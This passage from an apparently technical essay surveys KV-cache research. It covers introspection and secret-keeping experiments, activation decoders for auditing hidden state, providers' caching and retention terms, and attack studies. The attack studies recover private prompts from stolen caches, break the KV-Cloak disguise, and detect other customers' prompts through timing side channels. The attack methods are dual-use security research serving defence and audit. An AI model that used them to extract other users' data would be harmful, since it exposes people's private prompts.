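Lederman and Mahowald raise a similar objection to the list test. They argue that it shows that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognizes them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The effect appears in more than one model, but larger models responded differently to the prompts. The explanatory document helped Qwen2.5-72B but reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

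Two caches with the same transcript led to different answers, which matters more for a stored cache than the disagreement about introspection. In the forum post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that transformers are "stateful within a conversation". Recomputing the cache from the text makes no difference in an ordinary conversation, but in this experiment it would have removed the concept, because the concept never came from the text.

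### Secrets that models claim to keep

If a cache can carry a concept that appears nowhere in the text, a model might also be able to store a hidden choice there, such as a number it was asked to think of, and stick to it. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025.

In the number-guessing game, the user asks the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. The conversation then contains a reply in which the model confirms that it has done so. In separate trials, the user asks "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", then the same about 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. A player who always picks one number and answers honestly must satisfy

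P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

because exactly one answer is "yes" for any given choice. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models said they had thought of a number and then denied almost every one.

A few models' sums came close to 1, including 1.085 for one version of GPT-4o. But the same model's sum was 2.18 when the range had three numbers and 0.08 when it had 20, so the result near 1 was probably a coincidence. Models said "yes" most often to seven, which is also a favourite among people.

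In the yes-no game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game stopped early if no object in a list of 60 fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never reached the end of a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed all 250 in 13.5% of its games.

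Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden choice, but their control casts doubt on this. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% of the games. Most of its failures must have had another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects. The number-guessing game is better evidence that the model lacks a stable hidden choice.

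In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers and answer yes-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which number it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed every time. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in an internal belief.

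That interpretation assumes the model had made a choice it could drift from. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, questions this assumption with tests of two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The user lists ten options, tells the model to choose one secretly and asks it to respond only with "DONE". Every run then has the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. If the model says "three" in one run and "seven" in another, the difference must have arisen when it answered.

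The answers were spread across all ten options, which suggests that the models did not settle on the same option every time. They could keep to a secret choice when the text stated one. If it said the choice was number eight, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and repeated questions produced almost no drift.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof based on the same idea. Suppose a model hosts a game of hangman, and the letters revealed so far fit both "later" and "water". The player guesses L. The host must say yes if the word is "later" and no if it is "water". A model that works only from the visible conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both.

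Despite its broader wording, the proof rules out only a secret that can differ between games with identical transcripts. It allows a model that always chooses "later" after this particular opening, because that model would answer consistently and its choice would follow from the conversation. Saving the KV cache would not make the excluded kind of secret possible, because the visible conversation determines the contents of its unaltered cache.

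Hidden reasoning does make a difference. A reasoning model can write down a word before it replies, but chat software usually discards the reasoning after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. After four turns, they copied the conversation and asked for the secret in one copy. In the others, they asked about five possible words, one at a time. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed:

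| What the model kept between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All its hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The notes were ordinary text, usually under 100 tokens. They were less reliable when the model played a patient with a hidden illness, where scores ranged from 18% to 96%.

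Baldelli and colleagues also document hangman failures in ChatGPT (with GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models face the same constraint if they keep only the visible conversation, because the constraint comes from identical inputs, not a lack of skill.

The failed guessing games are therefore compatible with the other two experiments. A summary in Memento carries traces of a block because the model read the block, and researchers put the injected concept in the cache themselves. But asking a model to choose silently adds nothing to the computation that could distinguish one choice from another. Once the model writes its choice down, even in reasoning that the user never sees, a cache that includes the reasoning can preserve it. An auditor would then need the reasoning text as well as the visible conversation to find the choice.

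### Reading a stored state

The simplest way to find out what a cache contains is to load it and ask the model. One weakness of this method appeared in the injection experiment, where the model usually answered "no" even though its middle layers still carried the concept. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, measured another weakness on unmodified caches.

In one experiment, models read descriptions such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. Researchers then blocked access to the descriptions and asked what was in one of the boxes. The models could use only the cached entries of the swap instruction, which names the boxes but not the items. Three models from Meta and Mistral answered at most 6% of these questions correctly.

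Wu and Shomali then trained a reader, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights that were active only while it processed the question and answer. The original model still produced the cache. The reader answered 75–100% of the questions correctly, so the information must have been in the cache entries. A model's failure to report something is therefore poor evidence that its cache does not contain it. This matters when software drops some tokens from a cache, because the remaining entries may still hold facts from the missing text.

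The trained reader recovered values that an instruction used or changed, but not the values of variables the instruction didn't mention. It worked only for the kinds of tasks in its training and was less accurate when given the full text. On unseen examples of a similar task with program code, it scored 61–69%, against 15% for the untrained model. Like the passcode probe, it answers a question that the researchers chose in advance, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

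Other methods try to describe an internal state in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compares an oracle with an agent that needs no special training and searches a collection of known activations for similar ones. It also tests a method in which a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into separate features and a language model guesses the answer from them. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides activations into regions and looks for regions that appear only after further training.

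Both works tested whether their methods could find a model's secret word. The second used 21 models, each of which had learned to give clues about a word without saying it. Its method read only two formatting tokens at the start of each reply, where the word could not appear.

| Method | Source | Result on secret words |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | *Retrieval is Enough* | Average score of 0.79 |
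| Agent that searches known activations | *Retrieval is Enough* | Average score of 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a language model | *Retrieval is Enough* | Average score of 0.51 |
| Exemplar partitioning | *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* | Ranked the word first for 12 of 21 models and in the top four for 17 |

All these results come from activations, not saved keys and values. Nobody appears to have measured how accurately such a decoder can describe a stored KV cache in words. An auditor with the full text and the model could recompute the activations and decode them. For a compacted or trained cache, there may be no text that produces matching activations, so the decoder would have to work directly on the keys and values.

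A decoder can also produce a fluent description of something that isn't there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, includes a control for this. The oracle reads the activations of the model with the secret word while that model answers unrelated questions, such as 15 times 27. An oracle that still names the secret word is probably guessing from its own training. Auditing caches with a decoder would require a similar control, including some caches known not to contain the fact in question.

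## What commercial services keep and for how long

Commercial AI services routinely store KV caches between requests. Developers often send the same long instructions many times, or resend a growing conversation with each new message. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the cache of the repeated opening and loads it instead of running the prefill again. OpenAI turns this on by default for the models that support it. The caches last for minutes or hours, and the customer usually still has the text they were computed from.

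### How a request finds a saved prefix

For each request, an OpenAI model processes a hidden system message from the company, tool definitions, the developer's instructions and then the conversation. OpenAI stores the KV tensors (arrays of keys and values) for this sequence, not the tokens themselves. A later request can reuse the tensors only up to the first point where it differs from the earlier one.

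Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how the server finds a match. The developer or the server marks a breakpoint, the place where the reusable part of the prompt ends. The server then works through these steps:

1. It computes a hash of everything up to the breakpoint and looks for a saved cache with the same hash.
2. If there is none, it moves back one block at a time, a block being a unit such as a message or a document. It checks at most 20 positions for each breakpoint.
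3. It loads the longest match it finds, and the model prefills the rest.
4. It saves a new cache at the breakpoint.

Small changes can make this search fail. Suppose a prompt has five blocks of fixed instructions and a sixth that contains the current time, with the breakpoint after the sixth. The server saves a cache only at the sixth block, and the time is different in the next request. Searching back through the first five blocks finds nothing, because the server never saved a cache there. The developer pays to save a new cache with every request and never reuses one. Moving the breakpoint to the fifth block solves the problem.

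Changing a tool definition invalidates the whole cache. Anthropic explains that switching models in Claude Code, a programming agent, does the same, because each model has its own cache and has to recompute even identical text. These rules enforce two conditions of Kfir and Kfir's exactness lemma, which are that the complete prefix and the weights must be the same.

A saved prefix can include reasoning that an application does not show its users. If a developer sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with the conversation, the server caches it with everything else, and recent Claude models keep it in their input by default. An auditor would need that reasoning as well as the visible conversation, as in the hangman experiments.

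Anthropic tells developers that a response with caching is identical to the one they would get without it. If that means word for word, the claim is too strong, because rounding on ordinary hardware can change a word. OpenAI says only that caching does not change how the model generates its output, and warns that identical requests may produce different answers.

### What caching costs

Providers charge extra to save a prefix and much less to reuse it. Let w be the price of processing and saving a prefix and r the price of reusing it, both as multiples of the ordinary price of reading it. Then N requests with the same prefix cost

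w + (N − 1) · r

For most recent OpenAI models with the standard cache lifetime, the write price w is 1.25 times the ordinary reading price, and the read price r is 0.1 times. One write and nine reads therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times as much as a single ordinary reading, compared with 10 times without caching. Caching is cheaper from the second request, when the total is 1.35 instead of 2. A longer lifetime raises w to 2.5, so caching is cheaper only from the third request.

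The discount is larger for some of the newest models. With Claude Fable 5.2, a million input tokens cost $8 to read normally, $10 to save for five minutes and $0.20 to reuse. If a user asked ten questions about a 100,000-token document, processing the document would cost a total of $8.00 without caching and $1.18 with it.

These prices encourage developers to leave old text in place. OpenAI advises them to add new messages instead of rewriting earlier ones, because summarizing or shortening a conversation can prevent reuse from the first changed token onward. If a developer removes a customer's address from an early message, they lose the discount on everything after it for one request.

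### How long the caches last

For GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can choose a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. OpenAI may keep a cache for longer, up to 24 hours, and says that the 12-hour option does not set a deletion deadline. A developer who chooses 30 minutes therefore has no assurance that the data will be deleted by then. The chosen period determines how long the developer can reuse the cache at the lower price.

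The tensors may be kept encrypted in storage on the GPU machines. Older models have two cache settings. The in-memory setting usually keeps caches for 5 to 10 minutes without use, and for an hour at most. The extended setting typically keeps them for about 30 minutes but can keep them for 24 hours. If a model supports both, the default is in-memory for organizations with zero data retention and extended for others. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 does not support the in-memory setting.

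Anthropic lets developers keep a cache for five minutes or one hour, and each use renews the period. The period starts when a request begins, so if Claude takes four minutes to write an answer under the five-minute option, the developer has about one minute left to send the next message. These periods are minimums, after which the company deletes the cache "promptly, though not immediately". It says it holds caches and their hashes only in memory and does not store them at rest, such as on disk.

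Neither company lets customers clear a cache by hand. If a user asks a developer to erase a conversation, the developer can delete its own copy of the text but must wait for the provider's cache to expire. Developers can prevent the caching feature from creating a cache. For GPT-5.6 and later, they can choose explicit mode and mark no breakpoints. On Anthropic's Messages API, caching is off unless they request it, but it is always on in the company's service for hosting agents.

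Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares caches between organizations, even if they send identical prompts. Anthropic also separates caches between workspaces within an organization on its own service and on Microsoft Foundry, but only between organizations on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages. A developer using OpenAI's service can attach a different key to each customer's requests, which also helps prevent one customer from probing for another's prompts.

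The terms can change when a customer uses a model through another company's cloud. For Claude models, Google Cloud says that it uses the hashes it stores for caching only for that purpose, but that its additional protections for "Customer Data" do not apply to them. Customers can ask Google Cloud support to disable prompt caching for a project.

### Text usually lasts longer

For an ordinary customer, the cache is often the shortest-lived copy of a conversation. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Its main interface also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off.

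| Stored data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Up to 24 hours | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, then prompt deletion |
| Prompts and responses kept to detect misuse | Up to 30 days by default | 30 days for the newest models, with exceptions |
| Conversations or agent sessions stored for the developer | Until the developer deletes them | Until the developer deletes them |
| Content flagged by safety systems | Depends on the arrangement | Up to 2 years |

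Zero data retention removes most of the text but not necessarily the cache. OpenAI lists its main text interfaces as eligible for zero data retention but notes that prompt caching may store encrypted tensors for up to 24 hours. After the model has answered, the cache could be the provider's only remaining record of the prompt. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models to investigate severe risks.

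Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as not storing prompts or responses at rest after the model has answered. Prompt caching is eligible, but message threads, in which Anthropic holds a conversation's text on its servers, are not. But Anthropic keeps threads only in memory, encrypts them and deletes them within an hour of their last use. A one-hour KV cache of the same conversation would also stay in memory and could remain slightly longer. The main documented difference is that a thread contains text and a cache contains numbers computed from it. That is a weak reason to treat them differently, because Nikolaou and colleagues' proof suggests that the numbers identify the text.

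Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models. It requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models unless it expressly authorizes an exception, and it applies its policies for these models on other companies' clouds too. The trade-press article *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, from CX Today, reports that the company changed course after business customers objected. But Anthropic's documentation still stated the requirement and its exception in late November 2026, so a customer would have to check its contract.

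Providers keep text partly to detect and investigate misuse. Even with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses. One OpenAI arrangement combines automated safety monitoring with zero data retention. A prompt cache would be a poor substitute for logs, because it expires quickly and an investigator would need the matching model to use it.

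### Why a prompt cache is not a searchable memory

Suppose a user opens a new chat after a week and asks what they decided about the holiday. Prompt caching can't recover the answer, even if the old cache still exists, because the new request doesn't begin with the old conversation and so its hash doesn't match. A hash also contains no usable information about meaning, so the server can't use it to find conversations about travel.

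A request matches the cache only if it starts with the whole old conversation, which the developer can resend or the provider can add from stored text. Either way, the model already has the information in its input, and the cache only saves the work of processing it again.

Some caches outlast a session. A company can keep the instructions for its customer-service assistant in a 12-hour cache and reuse them for thousands of customers. Such a cache meets Han and colleagues' definition of long-term memory in a narrow sense, but it covers only the part that all the requests share, so one customer's conversation does not carry over to the next.

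This also limits the safety risk of prompt caching, which is mainly that the cache holds another copy of sensitive information and that an outsider might learn something by observing or stealing that copy.

### How long a cache remains useful

A provider wastes computation if it deletes a cache too early and storage if it keeps the cache too long. Chen, Waddington and colleagues studied this trade-off in *The Storage View of KV Cache* (2026), using 11 traces, which are records of requests to AI systems. Five traces came from systems in real use, five from benchmarks and one from their own runs of a research agent. Where the records allowed it, they divided the input into small blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and counted how many blocks could have come from a cache of unlimited size.

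The share ranged from 20% for the research agent to 99% for an agent in a simulated telecom help desk. The research agent called the model about 40 times per task, but these calls were spread over about 33 separate histories, so few of them began with the same text.

In WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, 74% of blocks were reusable, mostly because each message repeated the earlier conversation. The figure was similar in RAGBench, a set of questions about documents, at 71%, but all the reuse came from other sessions that began with the same instructions and documents.

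Programming agents on the SWE-bench benchmark could reuse 98% of their blocks. Only 0.4% of that reuse was across sessions, and 99% of the cross-session reuse involved the system instructions and tool definitions. In the telecom test, about two-fifths of the cross-session reuse involved users' messages, probably because benchmarks repeat the same tasks. Real customers seldom write long passages that match word for word from the beginning.

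Chen and colleagues then tested deleting a conversation's cache after a fixed period without use. For a consumer chat service in China, a one-minute limit preserved only 22% of the reuse within conversations, and a five-minute limit preserved 73%. People often take several minutes to read an answer and reply.

A 30-minute limit preserved nearly all of it, but in the chat service and two other workloads, 78–82% of the data then held for individual sessions was useless because those sessions had already ended. If OpenAI's traffic is similar, its 30-minute minimum means most of the private conversation data in its caches will never speed up another answer.

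Chen and colleagues propose that the serving software signal the storage system when a session ends, so that the system can immediately delete the session's private data and keep only data shared with other sessions. They suggest this to save space, but it would also reduce unnecessary retention. This is harder in ordinary chat, where the software can't reliably detect the end of a conversation because a user may close the window and return the next day.

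Data shared between sessions has no such natural end. In the four workloads with reported gaps between uses, 69–80% of gaps were shorter than a minute, but 4–10% were longer than an hour. Some of the traces cover only two hours, so they cannot show how often people would benefit from a cache the next day or month.

The study measures how useful stored caches could be, not what any provider keeps. It also assumes unlimited storage, whereas a real service may delete caches early when its storage is full.

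### Stored caches come without a recovery guarantee

A cache used as long-term memory should survive a disk failure, but Li and colleagues found no documented way to recover stored caches after a machine or storage failure in any of the 33 systems and operating modes they surveyed. None set formal rules for keeping a single session's cache, such as how much space it may use, when the software should delete it, and how to isolate it from other customers' data. The survey examined the design of serving software, not providers' contracts.

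The lack of a recovery guarantee is a small problem for prompt caching, because the server can rebuild a lost cache by prefilling the text again. If a trained or repeatedly compacted cache were the only record of a memory, losing the cache would destroy the memory, so an operator who relied on one would need backups. The operator would then have to find those copies too when someone asked for deletion.

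### Whether customers can check deletion

Sending the same prompt again after the cache should have expired won't tell a developer whether the cache was deleted, whether the result is a cache hit or a cache miss.

If the server reports no match, the old cache may still exist. OpenAI keeps caches on individual machines, and during busy periods a request can go to a machine that doesn't have the right one. Changing the prompt or its settings can also prevent a match without deleting the old cache.

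A reported cache match does not prove that the server reused stored tensors either. For newer OpenAI models, the reported number of cached tokens is the number the company billed at the lower price, and the company notes that eligibility for this price does not guarantee reuse. Response times give some further evidence, but they also vary with the server's load.

Outside tests reveal even less about backups and internal access. Storage on a GPU machine, or in memory alone, makes an ordinary backup less likely, but a customer cannot inspect the machine to confirm that no copy exists. The customer also cannot see which employees have access or who controls the encryption keys. An independent auditor would need access to the provider's systems and records to check these points. The published terms are better evidence of what the companies have promised than of what happens on every server.

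### Whether storing a cache counts as keeping the prompt

Companies disagree about whether a provider that stores KV tensors can truthfully promise zero data retention. *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025) argues that it can. Clark writes for OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the answer, because it can offer more services with zero data retention if temporary caches do not count as retention.

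Clark describes three places where a cache may be stored. The GPU's memory holds it while the model answers, the server's main memory can take the overflow, and many providers also move caches to solid-state disks. Clark thinks nobody would call the first two retention. The dispute is about the disks, which keep their contents when the power is off.

The argument for excluding them is that the disk should hold only tensors and a one-way hash, with no text or tokens. The tensors exist briefly, are stored beside the GPUs rather than in a log, and are usually encrypted. Clark reports that large cloud companies confirmed they write no text to these disks. Groq and Cerebras, which run models on their own chips, keep their caches only in main memory.

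According to Clark, Google took the opposite position and treated implicit caching, which happens without a request from the customer, as retention that disqualified its Gemini models from zero data retention. Clark calls this overly conservative and says that customers who ask for zero retention do not usually mean to turn off caching.

Clark's case depends partly on the claim that stored tensors are not recoverable or meaningful as user data. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof makes this the weakest part of the case. Clark acknowledges that recent research has challenged the older view that recovery is very difficult, and recommends protecting the tensors.

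The practical part of the argument is stronger. A cache that lasts five minutes in memory creates much less exposure than a month of readable logs, and encryption makes a stolen disk less useful. These are reasons to consider short-term storage acceptable, but the data is still stored. The argument is also weaker for a 24-hour cache than for a five-minute one.

Clark adds that explicit caching never counts as retention, because the customer has asked for it. But the stored tensors can be the same whether or not the customer asked for caching. Consent may affect whether the storage is acceptable, but it does not change what someone could learn from the data.

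Whether a cache counts as retained data depends on how each company defines its terms. OpenAI classifies cached tensors as "application state", which it defines as data that persists so that a feature can work, and it still allows caching with zero data retention. Anthropic's definition covers prompts and responses stored at rest, so it excludes a cache held in memory. A hospital or law firm that needs every copy of a prompt deleted immediately would have to ask about caches separately.

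OpenRouter lets customers avoid services that it lists as using implicit caching. Clark also reports that many more providers save tensors to disk than advertise caching or offer a discount for it, so avoiding the listed services may not be enough to avoid stored caches.

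## Attack studies that recover private text from caches

Researchers have attacked caches to test Clark's claim that stored tensors do not reveal user data. Some attacks require a copy of the stored keys and values, which a cloud company's employee or a thief might have. Others require only an ordinary account with a service whose customers share a cache. The attacker can then learn something about another customer's prompts from how quickly the service answers.

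### Recovering text from stolen keys and values

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, study an attacker who has both the KV cache and the model's weights. In their scenario, a cloud service runs a model inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the cloud company can't inspect. The software moves the large caches out of the sealed part for speed and, they say, almost never encrypts them. The attacker could be the cloud company itself, which often already has the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model.

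The simplest attack, inversion, runs the model's arithmetic backwards. A layer computes a token's value by multiplying the incoming vector x by a weight matrix:

value = x · W_v, so x = value · W_v⁻¹

In the first layer, x comes straight from the model's lookup table, so an attacker who finds x can identify the token. The same method works on keys once the attacker undoes the position rotation.

This requires an invertible matrix, which must be square. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023, the matrix is square because every attention head has its own keys and values, so the layer turns 4,096 numbers per token into another 4,096. Most newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, which gives the attacker 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns. The latent attention in DeepSeek's models also compresses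 the vector, so the attacker again has fewer equations than unknowns.

Inversion recovered text almost perfectly from the first layer of LLaMA-7B but not at all from that of Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention. Llama-3.2-1B was an exception among the grouped-query models, as inversion recovered nearly all the text from its first layer. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because its keys and values are unusually large relative to x, but that is doubtful because the ratio is one to four in both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Inversion failed in the deeper layers of every model, because x there already contains information from earlier tokens.

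The collision attack never runs anything backwards, so it does not depend on the attention design. It recovers one token at a time:

1. The attacker's own copy of the model reads the text recovered so far and ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
2. For a batch of 256 candidates, the copy computes the cache entry that each would produce at this position.
3. The attacker compares these entries with the stolen one. If a candidate is closer by more than three standard deviations than the batch average, the attacker accepts it and moves on to the next position.

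An attacker can recover text from the cache of any single layer. On Llama-3.2-1B, searching only the most probable eighth of the vocabulary preserved 96.1% of the recovery quality and cut the average time per layer from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds.

A wrong candidate occasionally passes the test, and the attacker then computes all later entries from the wrong text. If the right token is number r on the list, the chance of choosing it is

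P(success) = P(a wrong token fails the test)^(r−1) × P(the right token passes)

With the three-deviation rule, a wrong token passes 0.13% of the time. The attack recovers a token ranked 64th only if all 63 wrong tokens ahead of it fail the test, which happens about 92% of the time. That rate is too low for a long text with many such tokens. An attacker who can also submit known texts and see their caches can measure how closely right and wrong tokens usually match the cache, then set a better threshold.

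In the third attack, injection, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, appends "Repeat the previous content" and lets the model answer. This takes a single run but requires the cache of every layer.

Luo and colleagues tried the attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure, from 0 to 1, how much of the original wording the recovered text contains in the right order. Where the table has three scores, they are for the first, middle and last layers.

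| Model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision with measured threshold | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.45 |
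| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.36 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, attacked with the original weights | 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 |

The collision attack recovers nearly all the text from any of the three layers when it uses the right weights and a measured threshold. These models are small, but Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely produce different internal states, and nothing in that proof suggests that larger models would be safer.

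The last two rows show how much the weights matter. An attacker with the public Llama weights could still read much of a cache from a fine-tuned version. LLaMA-2-7B has the same dimensions as LLaMA-7B, but Meta trained it separately, and the attacks recovered almost nothing. A company that keeps its weights secret could use these methods on its own caches, but a thief who took a cache could not use them without stealing the weights too.

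### Disguise and encryption

Luo and colleagues looked for a protection that would not slow the model down or make it less accurate. Random noise strong enough to reduce Llama-3.2-1B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 33.5% to 26.2% still let the better collision attack recover almost the whole text.

Their own defence, KV-Cloak, disguises the cache before the software moves it. Serving software commonly divides a cache into blocks of 16 tokens. For each attention head, a block is a table K with one row per token, and KV-Cloak stores

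K′ = S · P · (K + A) · M

P shuffles the rows into a new random order for every block. M mixes the numbers within each row, and S mixes the rows with one another. A adds very large numbers that mark a row, so that the legitimate server can determine how P shuffled the block. S, M and A are secret. The server doesn't need to restore the original order, because each key already contains its token's position.

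With KV-Cloak, the three attacks produced text no closer to the original than a random string, and the models' accuracy did not fall. If the server builds M into the model's weights in advance, KV-Cloak adds 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45% of the prefill time. AES, a standard encryption method, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte in the same test, nearly as long as the prefill.

That comparison probably overstates how much encryption slows things down. The AES figure works out to a third of a gigabyte per second in a simple test program. Schelpe's software, which also encrypted its caches, restored them at about 2 to 6 gigabytes per second.

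KV-Cloak's designers acknowledge that its secrets need protected hardware and that the design does not yet cover models that compute with whole numbers. They also acknowledge that a long-running service would need a way to change the secrets regularly, a limit that turned out to be serious.

Luo and colleagues had argued that an attacker could not work out the secrets because a block of 16 rows has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, found a way around this. Their attacker sends a prompt that repeats one word many times. In the first layer, a token's value depends only on the token, so all 16 rows are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marked row still moves, which leaves 16 possible results. Subtracting one result from another cancels out the repeated word:

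C(i) − C(j) = (s(i) − s(j)) · aᵀ

where C(i) is the disguised block with the marker in row i, s(i) is the matching column of S, and a contains the secret numbers in the marker. From these differences and the known value of the repeated word, the attacker can calculate all the secrets. Seeing all 16 results takes about 54 blocks on average. In tests with 100 different sets of secrets, a prompt of 2,048 tokens was always long enough.

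The attacker can then remove the disguise from other users' blocks. Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, on eleven models with up to 32 billion weights. The method doesn't reveal the order of the tokens within a block. When a language model guessed the order, it put 28.6% of the tokens in the right position and reconstructed one of 602 prompts perfectly.

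The order often matters little, though. In another test, the attacker knew the rest of the message and had 100 candidates for a password, card number, name or similar detail. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker identified the right candidate 97.5% of the time.

The attacker must be able to read the disguised cache of their own prompt as well as the victim's, and the system must have used the same secrets for both. An employee with access to a shared store of caches might meet these conditions. After Yi and colleagues changed the secrets, the old calculations recovered only 0.4% of the tokens. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

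Yi and colleagues propose ordinary encryption instead, combined with a check that detects any change to the file. Their prototype took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect the cache of a prompt with up to 767 tokens, compared with 32 to 33 milliseconds for KV-Cloak, but its security does not depend on which prompts an attacker chooses. A delay of half a second matters little when the cache is stored on disk between sessions.

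Encryption at rest protects the cache only from people who don't have the key. The server has to decrypt the cache to use it, so a provider that holds the key can still recover the text.

### How a fast answer reveals someone else's prompt

An attacker without access to the tensors can look for the faster response that a saved prefix produces. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this difference with Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia A100 GPU. For a prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 33 milliseconds with the cache and 150 milliseconds without it.

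Suppose two law firms use a service with a shared cache, and the first suspects that the second is working on a particular contract. The first firm sends the contract's text as a prompt. The answer contains nothing from the second firm, but if it starts unusually quickly, someone has probably sent the same text recently.

The attacker can't confirm a result by repeating the measurement, because the first attempt saves the contract in the cache and makes the second attempt fast either way. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the signal also depends on prefix length, model size, server load and hardware.

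Some services make timing unnecessary by reporting how many tokens came from the cache.

### An audit of 17 services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers. They controlled both the victim and attacker accounts, so they did not access anyone else's data.

Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, which made an accidental match practically impossible. To measure an answer without the cache, they sent a new random prompt. To measure one with the cache, the victim account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and the attacker account then sent another that shared its first 95%. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

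D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

where F(t) is the share of answers that began within t seconds. They reported caching only if a gap of that size would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They tested first within one account, then between members of an organization, and finally between unrelated customers.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. It shared GPT-4o mini caches only within an organization, as its documentation said. Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Haiku.

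A negative test result does not prove that a provider stores nothing. DeepSeek's service reported cache matches, but its response times showed no difference.

Gu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's embedding model returned slightly different vectors when it used its cache. They suspect that the service stored the cache at lower precision. If so, this commercial cache did not meet the conditions of the exactness lemma.

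The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The 2025 audit describes tests from September and October 2024, not what these companies do now.

A later test found that customers can still share a cache when they reach a provider through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three kept customers' caches separate when the customers connected directly. But OpenRouter, the company that Clark writes for, sent its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them as one organization. Groq then reported cache matches between different OpenRouter customers in every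 case. OpenAI did so for 4.8% of requests, and response times revealed sharing at Fireworks. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials for the provider.

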